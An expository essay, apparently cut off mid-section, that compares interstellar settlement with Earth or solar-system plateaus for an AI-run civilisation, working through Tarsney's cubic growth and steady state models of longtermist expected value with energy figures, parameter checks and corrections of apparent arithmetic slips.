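# Whether an AI-enabled civilisation expands to other star systems or stays on Earth

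## The question and what is needed to follow it

Writers on the long-run future of civilisation mostly picture it in one of two ways. In the first, people or their machines settle other star systems and then travel on to further ones, and civilisation gains matter and energy for as long as it keeps expanding. In the second, civilisation stays near its original star. It stops growing because one planet and one star supply limited matter and energy, and life continues at a roughly constant scale until something ends it.

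Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the choice between these pictures less remote than it used to be. If AI systems come to do most research and robots most physical work, starships and giant solar power stations might arrive far sooner than human engineers alone could build them. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the progress of AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. She thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or comparable technology a year or two after they start inventing things. On the evidence so far, Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems would improve very fast once they did all AI research, but much less clear that enough of them could then build a starship in a couple of years. That depends on how hard starships are to build, which hardly anyone has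 tried to work out. So it remains open whether a civilisation that runs on AI labour would spread to other stars or level off at home.

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023) builds a small mathematical model of both pictures. In the cubic growth model, settlement spreads from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. In the steady state model, civilisation never settles other stars and produces the same value every year until it ends. AI plays only a small part in the paper, whose worked example is research on pandemics, and the paper does not establish which model would fit an AI-run economy.

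### Three outcomes

"Staying at home" covers two futures that differ enormously in size, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One possible outcome is a plateau on Earth. A plateau is a lasting end to growth in a civilisation's use of resources. In a plateau on Earth, civilisation would rely on the planet's materials and fuels and the sunlight that reaches it, perhaps with some satellites and a few research stations elsewhere.

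The other is a solar-system plateau, in which civilisation uses much of the Sun's output but never settles another star. The usual proposal for capturing that output is a Dyson swarm, a large collection of satellites around a star. A swarm avoids the engineering problems of an older idea, the Dyson sphere, which is a single shell around the star. A civilisation of this kind could take apart asteroids or even planets for building material and would be far larger than anything on Earth, but it would have stopped growing.

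Interstellar settlement is the remaining outcome. Civilisation, whether biological or mechanical, establishes itself around other stars and continues outwards from there.

Tarsney's wording shows how easy it is to confuse the two plateaus. In his introduction, the steady state model describes a humanity that "remains Earth-bound", but when he sets out the model, he assumes that humanity stays within the solar system. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, keeps only the Earth-bound version. Tarsney's numbers also mostly fit that version. He gives each future year roughly the value of a year in the present world, and he stops counting after 500 million years, about the earliest date at which a brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. He does not really believe that a civilisation that lasted that long would fail to move to Mars or the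 moons of Jupiter. He picks the figure to make his assumptions unfavourable to the conclusion he is testing. He also tries a variant in which the solar system supports a hundred times the present amount of value, which is a very low multiple for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm.

A second reason to keep the outcomes separate is that evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. Suppose someone shows that robots could fill the inner solar system with solar collectors within a century. That would be strong evidence against a plateau on Earth, but we would learn little from it about whether the same civilisation could reach another star, or would want to.

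### Energy and distance

Power, in watts, is the simplest common measure of the three outcomes. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives a somewhat higher total for the same year from the International Energy Agency (IEA), 655 exajoules or about 21 terawatts. The difference is negligible here, so 20 terawatts is close enough.

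*Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (Prša, Harmanec and colleagues, 2016) gives standard values of 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's output and 1,361 watts per square metre for the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, 6.378 million metres. Multiplying the disc's area by 1,361 gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, before clouds and ice reflect part of it back into space.

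| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | about 8,700 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | about 19 trillion |
| 200 billion stars, if each were as bright as the Sun | 7.7 × 10³⁷ | about 4 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is an upper limit for the Milky Way. Tarsney puts the number of its stars at about 200 billion, but most are red dwarfs, which are much dimmer than the Sun.

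A Dyson swarm that captured all the Sun's output would have about 2 billion times as much power as a civilisation using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it is a mistake to treat it as a form of staying on Earth. Settling the whole galaxy would increase the available power by a further factor of at most 200 billion. On a logarithmic scale, a civilisation that stops at the solar system is therefore not far from the midpoint between one that uses all of Earth's sunlight and one that fills the galaxy.

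These figures also show that present growth is almost certain to end. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts that year's growth in world energy demand at 1.3 per cent, which the agency describes as a slowdown. At that rate, human power use would take about 700 years to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 2,400 to match the Sun's entire output. Faster growth, which people expect from AI-run industry, would bring both dates much closer. Travel to other stars would not sustain the growth rate either, because no civilisation can expand faster than light, and a region that spreads at a fixed speed grows by a smaller fraction of its volume each year. Steady percentage growth in energy use is therefore temporary in all three outcomes, which differ in how much energy use grows and in what happens afterwards.

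Distance is the other obstacle. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away, or some 40 trillion kilometres. Neptune, the outermost planet, is about four light *hours* from the Sun, so the nearest star is roughly 9,000 times further away. Tarsney lists a few relevant speeds. Voyager 1, a space probe now leaving the solar system, moves at about 0.000057 of the speed of light and would need some 74,000 years to reach Proxima. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very small probes to nearby stars, aims for about a fifth of the speed of light, which would cut the trip to 21 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the value Tarsney uses for settlement, the journey takes 42 years. That is most of a human career, but it would be little obstacle for a machine that can switch itself off on the way.

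This is one reason why most serious proposals for interstellar settlement begin with machines. A self-replicating probe is a machine that reaches another star system, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. The attraction is in the arithmetic. If each probe makes two successful copies, 38 rounds of copying yield more probes than the Milky Way has stars, and the home civilisation has paid only for the first. (Real probes would sometimes fail or arrive at stars already taken, so the true number of rounds would be higher.)

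The idea of sending autonomous probes to other stars predates current AI by decades. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) traces it from Ronald Bracewell, who proposed messenger probes as an alternative to interstellar radio, to Frank Tipler, who argued that self-replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy. Opinions differ widely on how near the technology is. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats self-replication as a near-term capability for humanity. Epoch AI uses the same probes as its example of a technology whose difficulty someone ought to estimate properly, with explicit assumptions about the number and abilities of AI workers. No self-replicating probe exists today, so Epoch AI's more cautious position seems the right starting point.

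### Expected value and the terms that go with it

Economists and many philosophers compare actions with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Health economists measure value in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in health half as good counts as half a QALY.

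Suppose a fund can pay for either a clinic or a safety measure. The clinic would certainly give 100 people one extra healthy year each, so its expected value is 100 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The safety measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise destroy a million QALYs. Its expected value is 1,000 QALYs, ten times the clinic's, although there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that the money achieves nothing.

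Suppose the fund is also unsure how large the disaster would be. The loss would be a million QALYs if civilisation was going to stay on Earth and a billion if it was going to spread to other stars, and the fund gives spreading a probability of 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.99 × 1 million plus 0.01 × 1 billion, or just under 11 million QALYs, and the safety measure is worth about 11,000. Over nine tenths of that value comes from a future the fund considers very unlikely. A sceptic who wants to leave interstellar settlement out of the calculation therefore has to show that it is so improbable that it adds little to the expected loss, despite its size.

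Many philosophers think that reasoning has gone wrong when a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decides everything. Tarsney shares some of this unease and discusses it under the name of fanaticism.

The disaster that matters most in this literature is an existential catastrophe: an event that ends civilisation or permanently destroys most of its potential value. Human extinction is the plain case. A collapse with no recovery would count too, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Tarsney's worked example uses a narrower test, roughly whether the region of the universe that people could reach from Earth contains an intelligent civilisation at all. (On that test, a thriving society of AI systems that had wiped out humanity would seem to pass, which few people who work on AI risk would accept.)

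### Why the answer bears on priorities

The expected value of a measure against existential catastrophe is roughly the reduction in probability it achieves times the value of the future it protects. If the future is a million times larger, the same measure is worth a million times more. This is the main argument for longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. Tarsney gives two grounds for thinking the far future could be very large. The first is duration, since even a civilisation that ended when Earth became too hot could last another 500 million years. The second is extent, which depends mostly on which of the three outcomes occurs. The argument for protecting the future also assumes that it would be good on balance, because a larger future could contain more suffering as well as more happiness.

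But it is difficult to influence anything so far away. Experts forecast badly even over short periods. Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts, which Tarsney cites, found that accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, although Tarsney notes that it stayed above chance. He knows of no body of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that anyone could score. Societies may also be chaotic in the technical sense, so that small differences now produce large and unpredictable ones later. Even if an intervention works, its effects may not last. A measure might save civilisation from a pandemic this century, only for a war to destroy it 10,000 years later. Or, if the pandemic had caused human extinction, another intelligent species might eventually have arisen in humanity's place. Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for occurrences like these, after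 which the original intervention makes no further difference. Their frequency largely determines how much of a large future anyone today can claim to affect.

The size of the future strengthens the case for trying to influence it, and the fading of influence over time weakens that case, so the balance depends on the numbers. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which he expects to yield 10,000 QALYs. The other is reducing existential risk, where he counts only the benefits that fall more than 1,000 years from now. He grants the longtermist precise probabilities, a moral theory that adds up everyone's welfare, and the rule of maximising expected value. His empirical assumptions mostly favour the other side, with low guesses for how much risk the money removes and how many people a settled star supports. Even on these assumptions,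 the case for spending on the far future looks plausible to him if the model includes interstellar settlement, but he finds it much harder to make, though not impossible, if settlement is left out.

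## The cubic growth model

### The comparison

Tarsney calls the $1 million grant for public health N and the $1 million grant for reducing existential risk L. He bases his figure of 10,000 QALYs for N on 2021 estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at about $3,000. At that cost, $1 million would save about 333 lives, and he counts each life as 30 QALYs. He uses 10,000 QALYs as his unit of value and calls it a valon, so N is worth 1 valon by definition. L is the better grant if its expected value, EV(L), is more than 1 valon.

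Since he counts only benefits more than 1,000 years away, time zero in the model is the year 3022. All that L does is raise, very slightly, the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists at that date. From then on, civilisation becomes more valuable every year because it settles more stars. But the chance that the grant still makes a difference falls every year, because a nullifying event may have happened in the meantime. One equation combines the two trends:

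EV(L) = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n((t − tₗ) × s)] × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

The integral adds up the value of every year from t = 0 until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years from now.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | rise in the probability that civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | value produced on Earth each year | 600,000 valons |
| vₛ | value produced around each settled star each year | 30,000 valons |
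| n(x) | number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| s | speed at which settlement spreads | 0.1 light years per year |
| tₗ | year in which settlement begins | 0 (the year 3022) |
| r | expected number of nullifying events per year | left open |

The square bracket is the value that civilisation produces in year t. By then the frontier of settlement is (t − tₗ) × s light years from Earth. The function n converts that distance into a number of stars, and vₛ converts that number into valons. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by year t. If r is 0.0001, or one event every 10,000 years on average, this probability is 90 per cent after 1,000 years, 37 per cent after 10,000 and about 0.005 per cent after 100,000. For any r above zero, the factor eventually shrinks faster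 than the cube of time grows, so the total would be finite even if the stars burned for ever.

### Where the numbers come from

To estimate p, Tarsney first asks how much humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next thousand years if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period. He takes 1 per cent as a safe minimum. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over a thousand years. A million dollars pays about ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of that total. Two trillionths of 1 per cent gives an estimate for p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

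Tarsney thinks this value of p is far too low, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last, and work done now can prevent disasters that work done in 500 years cannot. He cites a 2017 paper on biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie whose figures imply a p of between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate by Benjamin Todd, also from 2017, implies 10⁻⁷. EV(L) is proportional to p, so Todd's figure would multiply every result in this section by five million. Tarsney keeps the low number, in line with his policy of choosing empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to L.

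He admits that his choice of speed, a tenth of the speed of light, is an exception to this policy. A truly pessimistic choice would be the speed of Voyager 1, but settlement would then be so slow that the model would give almost the same results as one without settlement, unless r was extremely small. There is little evidence for the start date, but it turns out not to matter much. He keeps Earth's value at today's level, which he puts at 6 billion QALYs a year.

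He uses two star densities because stars are much more crowded in the galaxy than in the space around it. The far edge of the Milky Way's disc is about 130,000 light years from Earth, so he treats the galaxy's 200 billion stars as spread evenly through a sphere of that radius. Beyond that, he uses the average density of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 200 trillion stars within a radius of 55 million light years, making stars about 76,000 times scarcer than in the inner sphere. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers reach the edge of the inner sphere after 1.3 million years, and growth then slows sharply.

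Tarsney considers the remaining parameter, r, both the most important and the hardest to estimate. He suggests only that it is below 0.01 per year and reports results for a wide range of values.

### Two estimates of what a star is worth

The value of a settled star depends on who lives there. In Tarsney's "Space Opera" scenario, humans or similar creatures live on Earth-like planets at familiar densities. He supposes that the average star supports 300 million of them, each with a life worth one QALY a year. That makes 300 million QALYs, or 30,000 valons, per star per year, a twentieth of what he assumes for Earth. He concedes that the population figure is rather arbitrary. It is low because many stars will have no good planets and most are red dwarfs.

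In the "Dyson Spheres" scenario, civilisation surrounds each star with solar collectors and uses the power to run computers that simulate minds with happy or otherwise valuable experiences. Tarsney takes his number from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that the average star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, shows roughly how to reach such a figure. Solar panels around a star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, and if each has 1,000 synapses and each synapse needs 100 operations per second, one brain needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁶ minds, and the entry gives a minimum of about 10²⁵. It also expresses doubt that 100 operations per second could faithfully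 simulate a synapse.

Tarsney considers Bostrom's estimate conservative within the scenario, because it assumes that the computers simulate whole human brains rather than something that needs less computing power, and that the simulated minds are no happier than healthy people are now. He leaves open the separate question of whether such minds would have experiences at all.

The conversion into valons seems to contain an error. If each star yields 10²⁵ QALYs a year and a valon is 10,000 QALYs, the star yields 10²¹ valons a year, but Tarsney's manuscript has 10²⁰. The version published in *Synthese* repeats the lower figure in a footnote. The error understates the value of the Dyson Spheres scenario by a factor of ten, which biases the comparison against the longtermist grant. It does not affect his main results, which use the Space Opera figure.

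Even with the lower number, L is worth far more than the health grant. Multiplying 10²⁰ valons by p gives 2 million expected valons per star per year. If nullifying events happened once a decade, far more often than Tarsney considers plausible, the chance of avoiding one during the 42 years it takes to reach the nearest star would be 1.5 per cent. If that star were an average one, it alone would still make L worth about 300,000 valons. On this view of value, L can beat the health grant without the settlement of a galaxy, and the same calculation could be done for the Sun without any starships. In the Space Opera scenario, by contrast, one star adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected valons a year. L then needs about 1.7 billion star-years (a star-year is one star settled for one year) to match the health grant, so the growth of settlement becomes essential.

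### Working the example by hand

Two simplifications reduce the integral to simple arithmetic. If r is 0.001 or less, Earth supplies under 4 per cent of the total, so its contribution can be ignored. If r is 10⁻⁵ or more, a nullifying event will almost certainly happen before settlers expand beyond the Milky Way, so the lower density there can be ignored too.

After t years, settlement fills a sphere with a radius of 0.1t light years. The volume of the sphere is about 0.0042t³ cubic light years. At 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year, it contains about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars, which means 92,000 stars after 10,000 years and 92 million after 100,000. Each star adds 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected valons a year, so all of them together add 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × t³. The equation becomes:

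EV(L) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × ∫ t³ e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Integration by parts lowers the power of t by one each time. The three rounds bring out factors of 3/r, 2/r and 1/r, and the integral that remains, of e⁻ʳᵗ alone, equals 1/r. The product is 6/r⁴, so:

EV(L) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴

At r = 10⁻⁴, r⁴ is 10⁻¹⁶ and L is worth about 3.3 valons, a little over three times as much as the health grant. At r = 10⁻⁵, r⁴ is 10⁻²⁰ and L is worth about 33,000 valons.

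The fourth power comes from three dimensions of space and one of time. If nullifying events become ten times rarer, the benefits of the grant last about ten times longer. The frontier therefore gets about ten times further from Earth, and a sphere with ten times the radius contains a thousand times as many stars. Each star also stays valuable for about ten times as long, so the total value is about ten thousand times greater.

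Setting the formula equal to 1 valon gives Tarsney's main result, which is that L beats N if r is below about 0.000135 per year (one nullifying event every 7,400 years). He places this threshold towards the high end of plausible long-term values of r, so he thinks L probably wins, but that someone could reasonably believe r is higher. His results for selected values are as follows.

| r (events per year) | Average time between events | EV(L) in valons | 99 per cent of the value has arrived by |
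|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.00000123 | 542 years |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.000344 | 10,000 years |
| 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,400 years | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.32 | 100,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47.4 million | 5.6 million years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 449 billion | 1 billion years |

The ten-thousandfold rule holds well in the middle of the table and fails at both ends. At r = 10⁻², civilisation rarely lasts long enough to settle much, and nearly all the value comes from Earth. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, EV(L) rises by a factor of only about 1,400, because settlers now often fill the Milky Way and then have to cross nearly empty space. The rule returns at still lower values of r, once the stars of other galaxies outnumber those of our own. (When Tarsney discusses uncertainty later in the paper,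 he gives 4.39 × 10¹² valons for r = 10⁻⁸. That is ten times the figure in his table, and the equation supports the table.)

### When the value arrives

The value added per year, t³e⁻ʳᵗ, is largest at t = 3/r. At the threshold, this is about 22,000 years after settlement begins, when the frontier is 2,200 light years away and civilisation has about a million stars. Only about 5 per cent of the total value comes from the first 10,000 years, and about a thousandth of 1 per cent from the first thousand. Almost none comes after 74,000 years, because a nullifying event has almost certainly happened by then.

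A case for L that barely succeeds therefore depends on events between roughly 10,000 and 74,000 years after 3022. This is short compared with the billions or trillions of years that people often associate with longtermism. Tarsney draws a similar lesson from the row for r = 10⁻⁵, where nearly all the value arrives within one or two million years. He suggests that if nullifying events are about that frequent, longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years.

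The same arithmetic means that AI would change little in this model by making interstellar travel possible sooner, although whether civilisation settles other stars at all matters a great deal. If AI systems did the engineering so quickly that settlement began in 2122 instead of 3022, the frontier would be 90 light years from Earth at time zero. But EV(L) at the threshold would rise by only about 13 per cent, and the threshold would move from 0.000135 to 0.000139. Tarsney also finds that a delay of 500 years lowers the threshold only to 0.000133.

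### How much the simplifications matter

EV(L) depends on the fourth power of r, so large errors in the other numbers move the threshold only a little. If the stars were ten times as valuable as Tarsney assumes, the threshold would rise by a factor of about 1.8, the fourth root of ten, to 0.00024. If the health grant were a hundred times better than he thinks, the threshold would fall to 0.000043. One can use this rule to judge most of the model's simplifications, including those he points out.

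Tarsney assumes a uniform star density. With 200 billion stars spread evenly through such a large sphere, his formula does not count a whole star until 22 light years from Earth, although Proxima Centauri is only 4.2 light years away. He recognises that this undercounts nearby stars, which is unfair to L. But nearby stars contribute little, because at the threshold most of the value comes from distances of 1,000 to 7,000 light years. The number of stars within that range matters more, and the galaxy's flat shape also begins to have an effect at those distances. If the average density there were ten times Tarsney's figure, the threshold would again rise to 0.00024.

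Tarsney also assumes that every star produces its full value from the moment settlers arrive. Real colonies would need time to build up. If each produced nothing for its first 1,000 years, L would lose about 13 per cent of its value at the threshold. A delay of 10,000 years would lower the threshold by about a quarter, to 0.000104. This assumption therefore makes little difference, provided that young colonies still send out ships on schedule. If they did not, the frontier would advance more slowly. Because the formula cubes the speed of settlement, halving that speed would divide EV(L) by eight and lower the threshold to about 0.00008.

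The assumption that r never changes is more serious. Many people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall over time, especially once civilisation has spread to many stars. Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he considers that hope speculative. He also points out that his model applies r only from 3022, by which time a dangerous period might be over. Suppose, for example, that r is 0.001 for the first 10,000 years, more than seven times the threshold, and then drops permanently to 0.00001. Civilisation has only about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding a nullifying event in the first period. Yet L is worth about 1.7 valons and beats the health grant, because the rare futures that get through are so valuable. A single average value of r can therefore be very misleading. Being unsure about r has a similar effect to r falling over time. Tarsney observes that if the true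 rate is constant but unknown, each quiet millennium is evidence that it is low, so the rate one should expect declines with time.

The model ignores the expansion of the universe, which makes little difference near the threshold but leads it to greatly overestimate the number of stars settled at the lowest values of r. Distant galaxies are moving away, and a ship that sets out too late or travels too slowly will never reach them. Arbital estimates that probes from Earth could ever reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. At r = 10⁻¹⁰, the lowest non-zero rate that Tarsney tabulates, almost all the value arrives within 100 billion years, and the formula gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ settled stars by then, three times Arbital's estimate. If r is zero, the number eventually reaches 10³⁰. Tarsney gives a value of about 10⁵⁷ valons for that case and warns readers not to take it seriously. The figure also appears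 to be a miscalculation, because the equation gives about 2 × 10³⁴. None of this affects his comparison, since L has overtaken N long before the expansion of the universe matters.

### Does value grow with resources?

The remaining assumption is harder to test because it concerns what civilisation does with its stars. Tarsney assumes that value is proportional to resources, because population grows roughly in proportion to the available matter and energy, and value grows in proportion to population. He acknowledges that efficiency has improved, since a modern physics textbook contains far more useful information than an ancient one and takes no more resources to produce. But he assumes that such gains will level off, which again favours N.

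A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the shape of such curves and expects a civilisation that wants resources to expand extremely fast for a while and then have nowhere left to go. Value would follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens at a ceiling set by the available energy. *How bad would human extinction be*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes both cubic and logistic growth among the 20 combinations of risk and value it examines.

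Tarsney's curve already flattens for a long time when settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way, so a ceiling there would not change the threshold. A much lower ceiling would weaken the case for L. If settlement stopped for good 1,000 light years from Earth, with about 92,000 stars, the threshold would fall to about 0.00004, or one nullifying event every 25,000 years. But the rapid expansion the commenter expects would bring more stars into use in the early millennia, when the grant is most likely to still matter. A logistic curve could therefore make L look better or worse than the cubic curve does, depending on how fast it rises and where it levels off.

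People also may not fill the space available to them. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that three errors inflate estimates of the value of reducing such risk: focusing on cumulative risk rather than risk per period, neglecting background risk, and neglecting population dynamics. Tarsney accounts for background risk through r. Population dynamics is a stronger objection to his model, because the equation doesn't explain why 300 million people would come to live around each new star. If low birth rates left settled stars with only 1 per cent of that number, EV(L) would fall by a factor of 100 and the threshold would fall to 0.000043. This worry applies mainly to the Space Opera scenario. A civilisation of digital minds could copy them as fast as it built computers, so its population would depend on its hardware and on how many minds it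 chose to run.

Tarsney also makes the simplifying assumption that L changes only whether an intelligent civilisation exists. As an example of what this leaves out, he gives research on aligning AI with human values, which might both make civilisation more likely to survive and improve life for those who live in it later. He expects that one of a grant's effects will usually be far larger than the rest, so counting only the largest loses little accuracy. For alignment research, though, the largest effect might well be on the quality of the future, and vₛ would then have to measure the difference between a good civilisation and a bad one instead of between a civilisation and none.

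## The steady state model and the height of a plateau

### The equation and its results

If civilisation never settles other stars, the equation for EV(L) loses its largest term. Only Earth's yearly value remains, and it stays constant for as long as civilisation lasts:

EV(L) = p × vₑ × ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ dt

The integral runs from t = 0, the year 3022, to a date T after which civilisation can no longer survive. Tarsney sets T at 500 million years. The solution is:

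EV(L) = p × vₑ × (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) / r

He keeps his earlier values for p (2 × 10⁻¹⁴) and vₑ (600,000 valons a year). Their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ valons, or about one hour of healthy life. This is the expected yield of L, the $1 million grant for reducing existential risk, for each year before the first nullifying event. N, the health grant, yields 10,000 healthy years, which L would match only if that event were about 83 million years away.

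The factor (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) matters only if civilisation has a fair chance of reaching the final date without a nullifying event. For larger values of r, the factor is almost exactly 1, so Tarsney's EV(L) is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ divided by r.

| r (events per year) | Average time between events | EV(L) in valons | 99 per cent of the value has arrived by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 461 years |
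| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 46,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 461,000 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 0.012 | 4.6 million years |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 million years | 1 | 365 million years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years | 4.72 | 494 million years |
| 0 | no events | 6 | 495 million years |

(For r = 10⁻⁵, Tarsney's manuscript has "460,517 million years" in the last column. The equation gives 460,517 years.)

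L therefore beats N only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The threshold in the cubic growth model was 0.000135, about 11,000 times higher. Tarsney considers the new threshold extremely demanding. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and he thinks the yearly chance of that could exceed the threshold even without counting wars or pandemics.

The two models' results are almost the same at r = 0.01 but diverge as r falls. At r = 0.0001, L is worth 3.32 valons with interstellar settlement and 0.00012 valons without it.

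The other parameters also matter much more in the steady state model. A tenfold error in the value of a star changes the threshold by a factor of only 1.8 in the cubic growth model, whereas a tenfold error in either vₑ or p changes it tenfold in the steady state model. Tarsney gives an example in which $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion (p = 10⁻¹⁰) and the solar system supports 100 times as much value as Earth does today. The threshold then rises to about 0.006, or one nullifying event every 167 years.

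Tarsney thinks even a civilisation confined to one planet could realistically stay below that rate. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of, made by Martin Rees in 2003, gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of not surviving the century, or 0.0069 a year, which is slightly too high for L to win. Other published estimates are lower, though Tarsney notes that they generally imply at least 0.0001. Most of the change in his example comes from multiplying p by 5,000. The hundredfold increase in value alone would raise the threshold only to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

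### How long Earth could last

Tarsney bases the final date on the brightening of the Sun, which will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years. The effect on plants depends partly on how carbon dioxide reacts with rock. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with silicate rocks and ends up as carbonate on the sea floor, and volcanoes eventually return it to the air. Warmth speeds up the reaction with rock, so a brighter Sun may remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would keep Earth cool but starve its plants. If the reaction depends only weakly on temperature, the carbon dioxide stays in the air and the plants eventually die of heat instead.

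In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plant life would last another 100 million years. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million, because some plants, such as maize and sugar cane, can survive on far less carbon dioxide than most. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) used newer data on rock weathering and raised the estimate for land plants to as much as 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) added sea-floor reactions and irregular volcanic activity to the model. They found that either could shorten the period, but that it would probably still exceed a billion years.

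Most of this work relied on simplified climate models that treat Earth as a single point or a line of latitudes. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional model and found that the simpler ones overestimate warming from a brighter Sun when carbon dioxide is constant. Plants would last 1.35 to 1.84 billion years if lack of carbon dioxide killed them and 1.68 to 1.87 billion if heat did. These are maximum lifetimes for two extreme cases. The 1.84 billion figure also rests on a tentative assumption that cacti and similar plants, or water plants, could live on a tenth of the carbon dioxide assumed necessary in earlier studies. But even 1.35 billion years is nearly three times Tarsney's limit.

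The extra time adds little to the value of L. If nullifying events never happened, extending T to 1.85 billion years would raise the maximum value of L from 6 valons to 22. But the threshold hardly changes, because at r = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a nullifying event is almost certain within the first 500 million years.

Engineers could also keep Earth habitable beyond the limit for plants. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) proposes a giant sunshade to block the ageing Sun and an artificial sun to replace it. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would supply the power, and relays would beam it to Earth as light. Harry estimates that those planets hold 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of suitable fuel. Earth receives 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, so the fuel would last 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years, about two million times Earth's present age.

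Harry makes a large assumption, that later generations could maintain the system throughout. By his own account, life on Earth could be gone within hours if the sunshade failed, so he includes a spare. The scheme would also need mines and factories across the solar system, so although people might still live only on Earth, their industry would long since have spread beyond it. In Tarsney's equation, 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years are worth hardly more than 500 million years unless r is below about 10⁻⁸. For higher values of r, nullifying events limit L long before the Sun does.

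### How high the line could be

"Steady" means only that value per year stays constant. The equation works equally well for a village and for a civilisation with trillions of members. Tarsney keeps vₑ at the present level but acknowledges that the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher.

For L to do as well as it does with interstellar settlement, the steady state model would have to match the cubic growth model's threshold of 0.000135. That would require a vₑ of about 6.75 billion valons a year, which is 11,000 times Tarsney's figure and equivalent to 67.5 trillion people in good health. Whether a civilisation on Earth could support so much value depends on how much power it could use and what it did with that power.

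### Sunlight and waste heat

Earth reflects roughly 30 per cent of the 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach it and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 6,000 times present human energy use. Collectors in orbit could catch some of the reflected light, but to raise the total above 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts they would have to gather light that would otherwise miss the planet.

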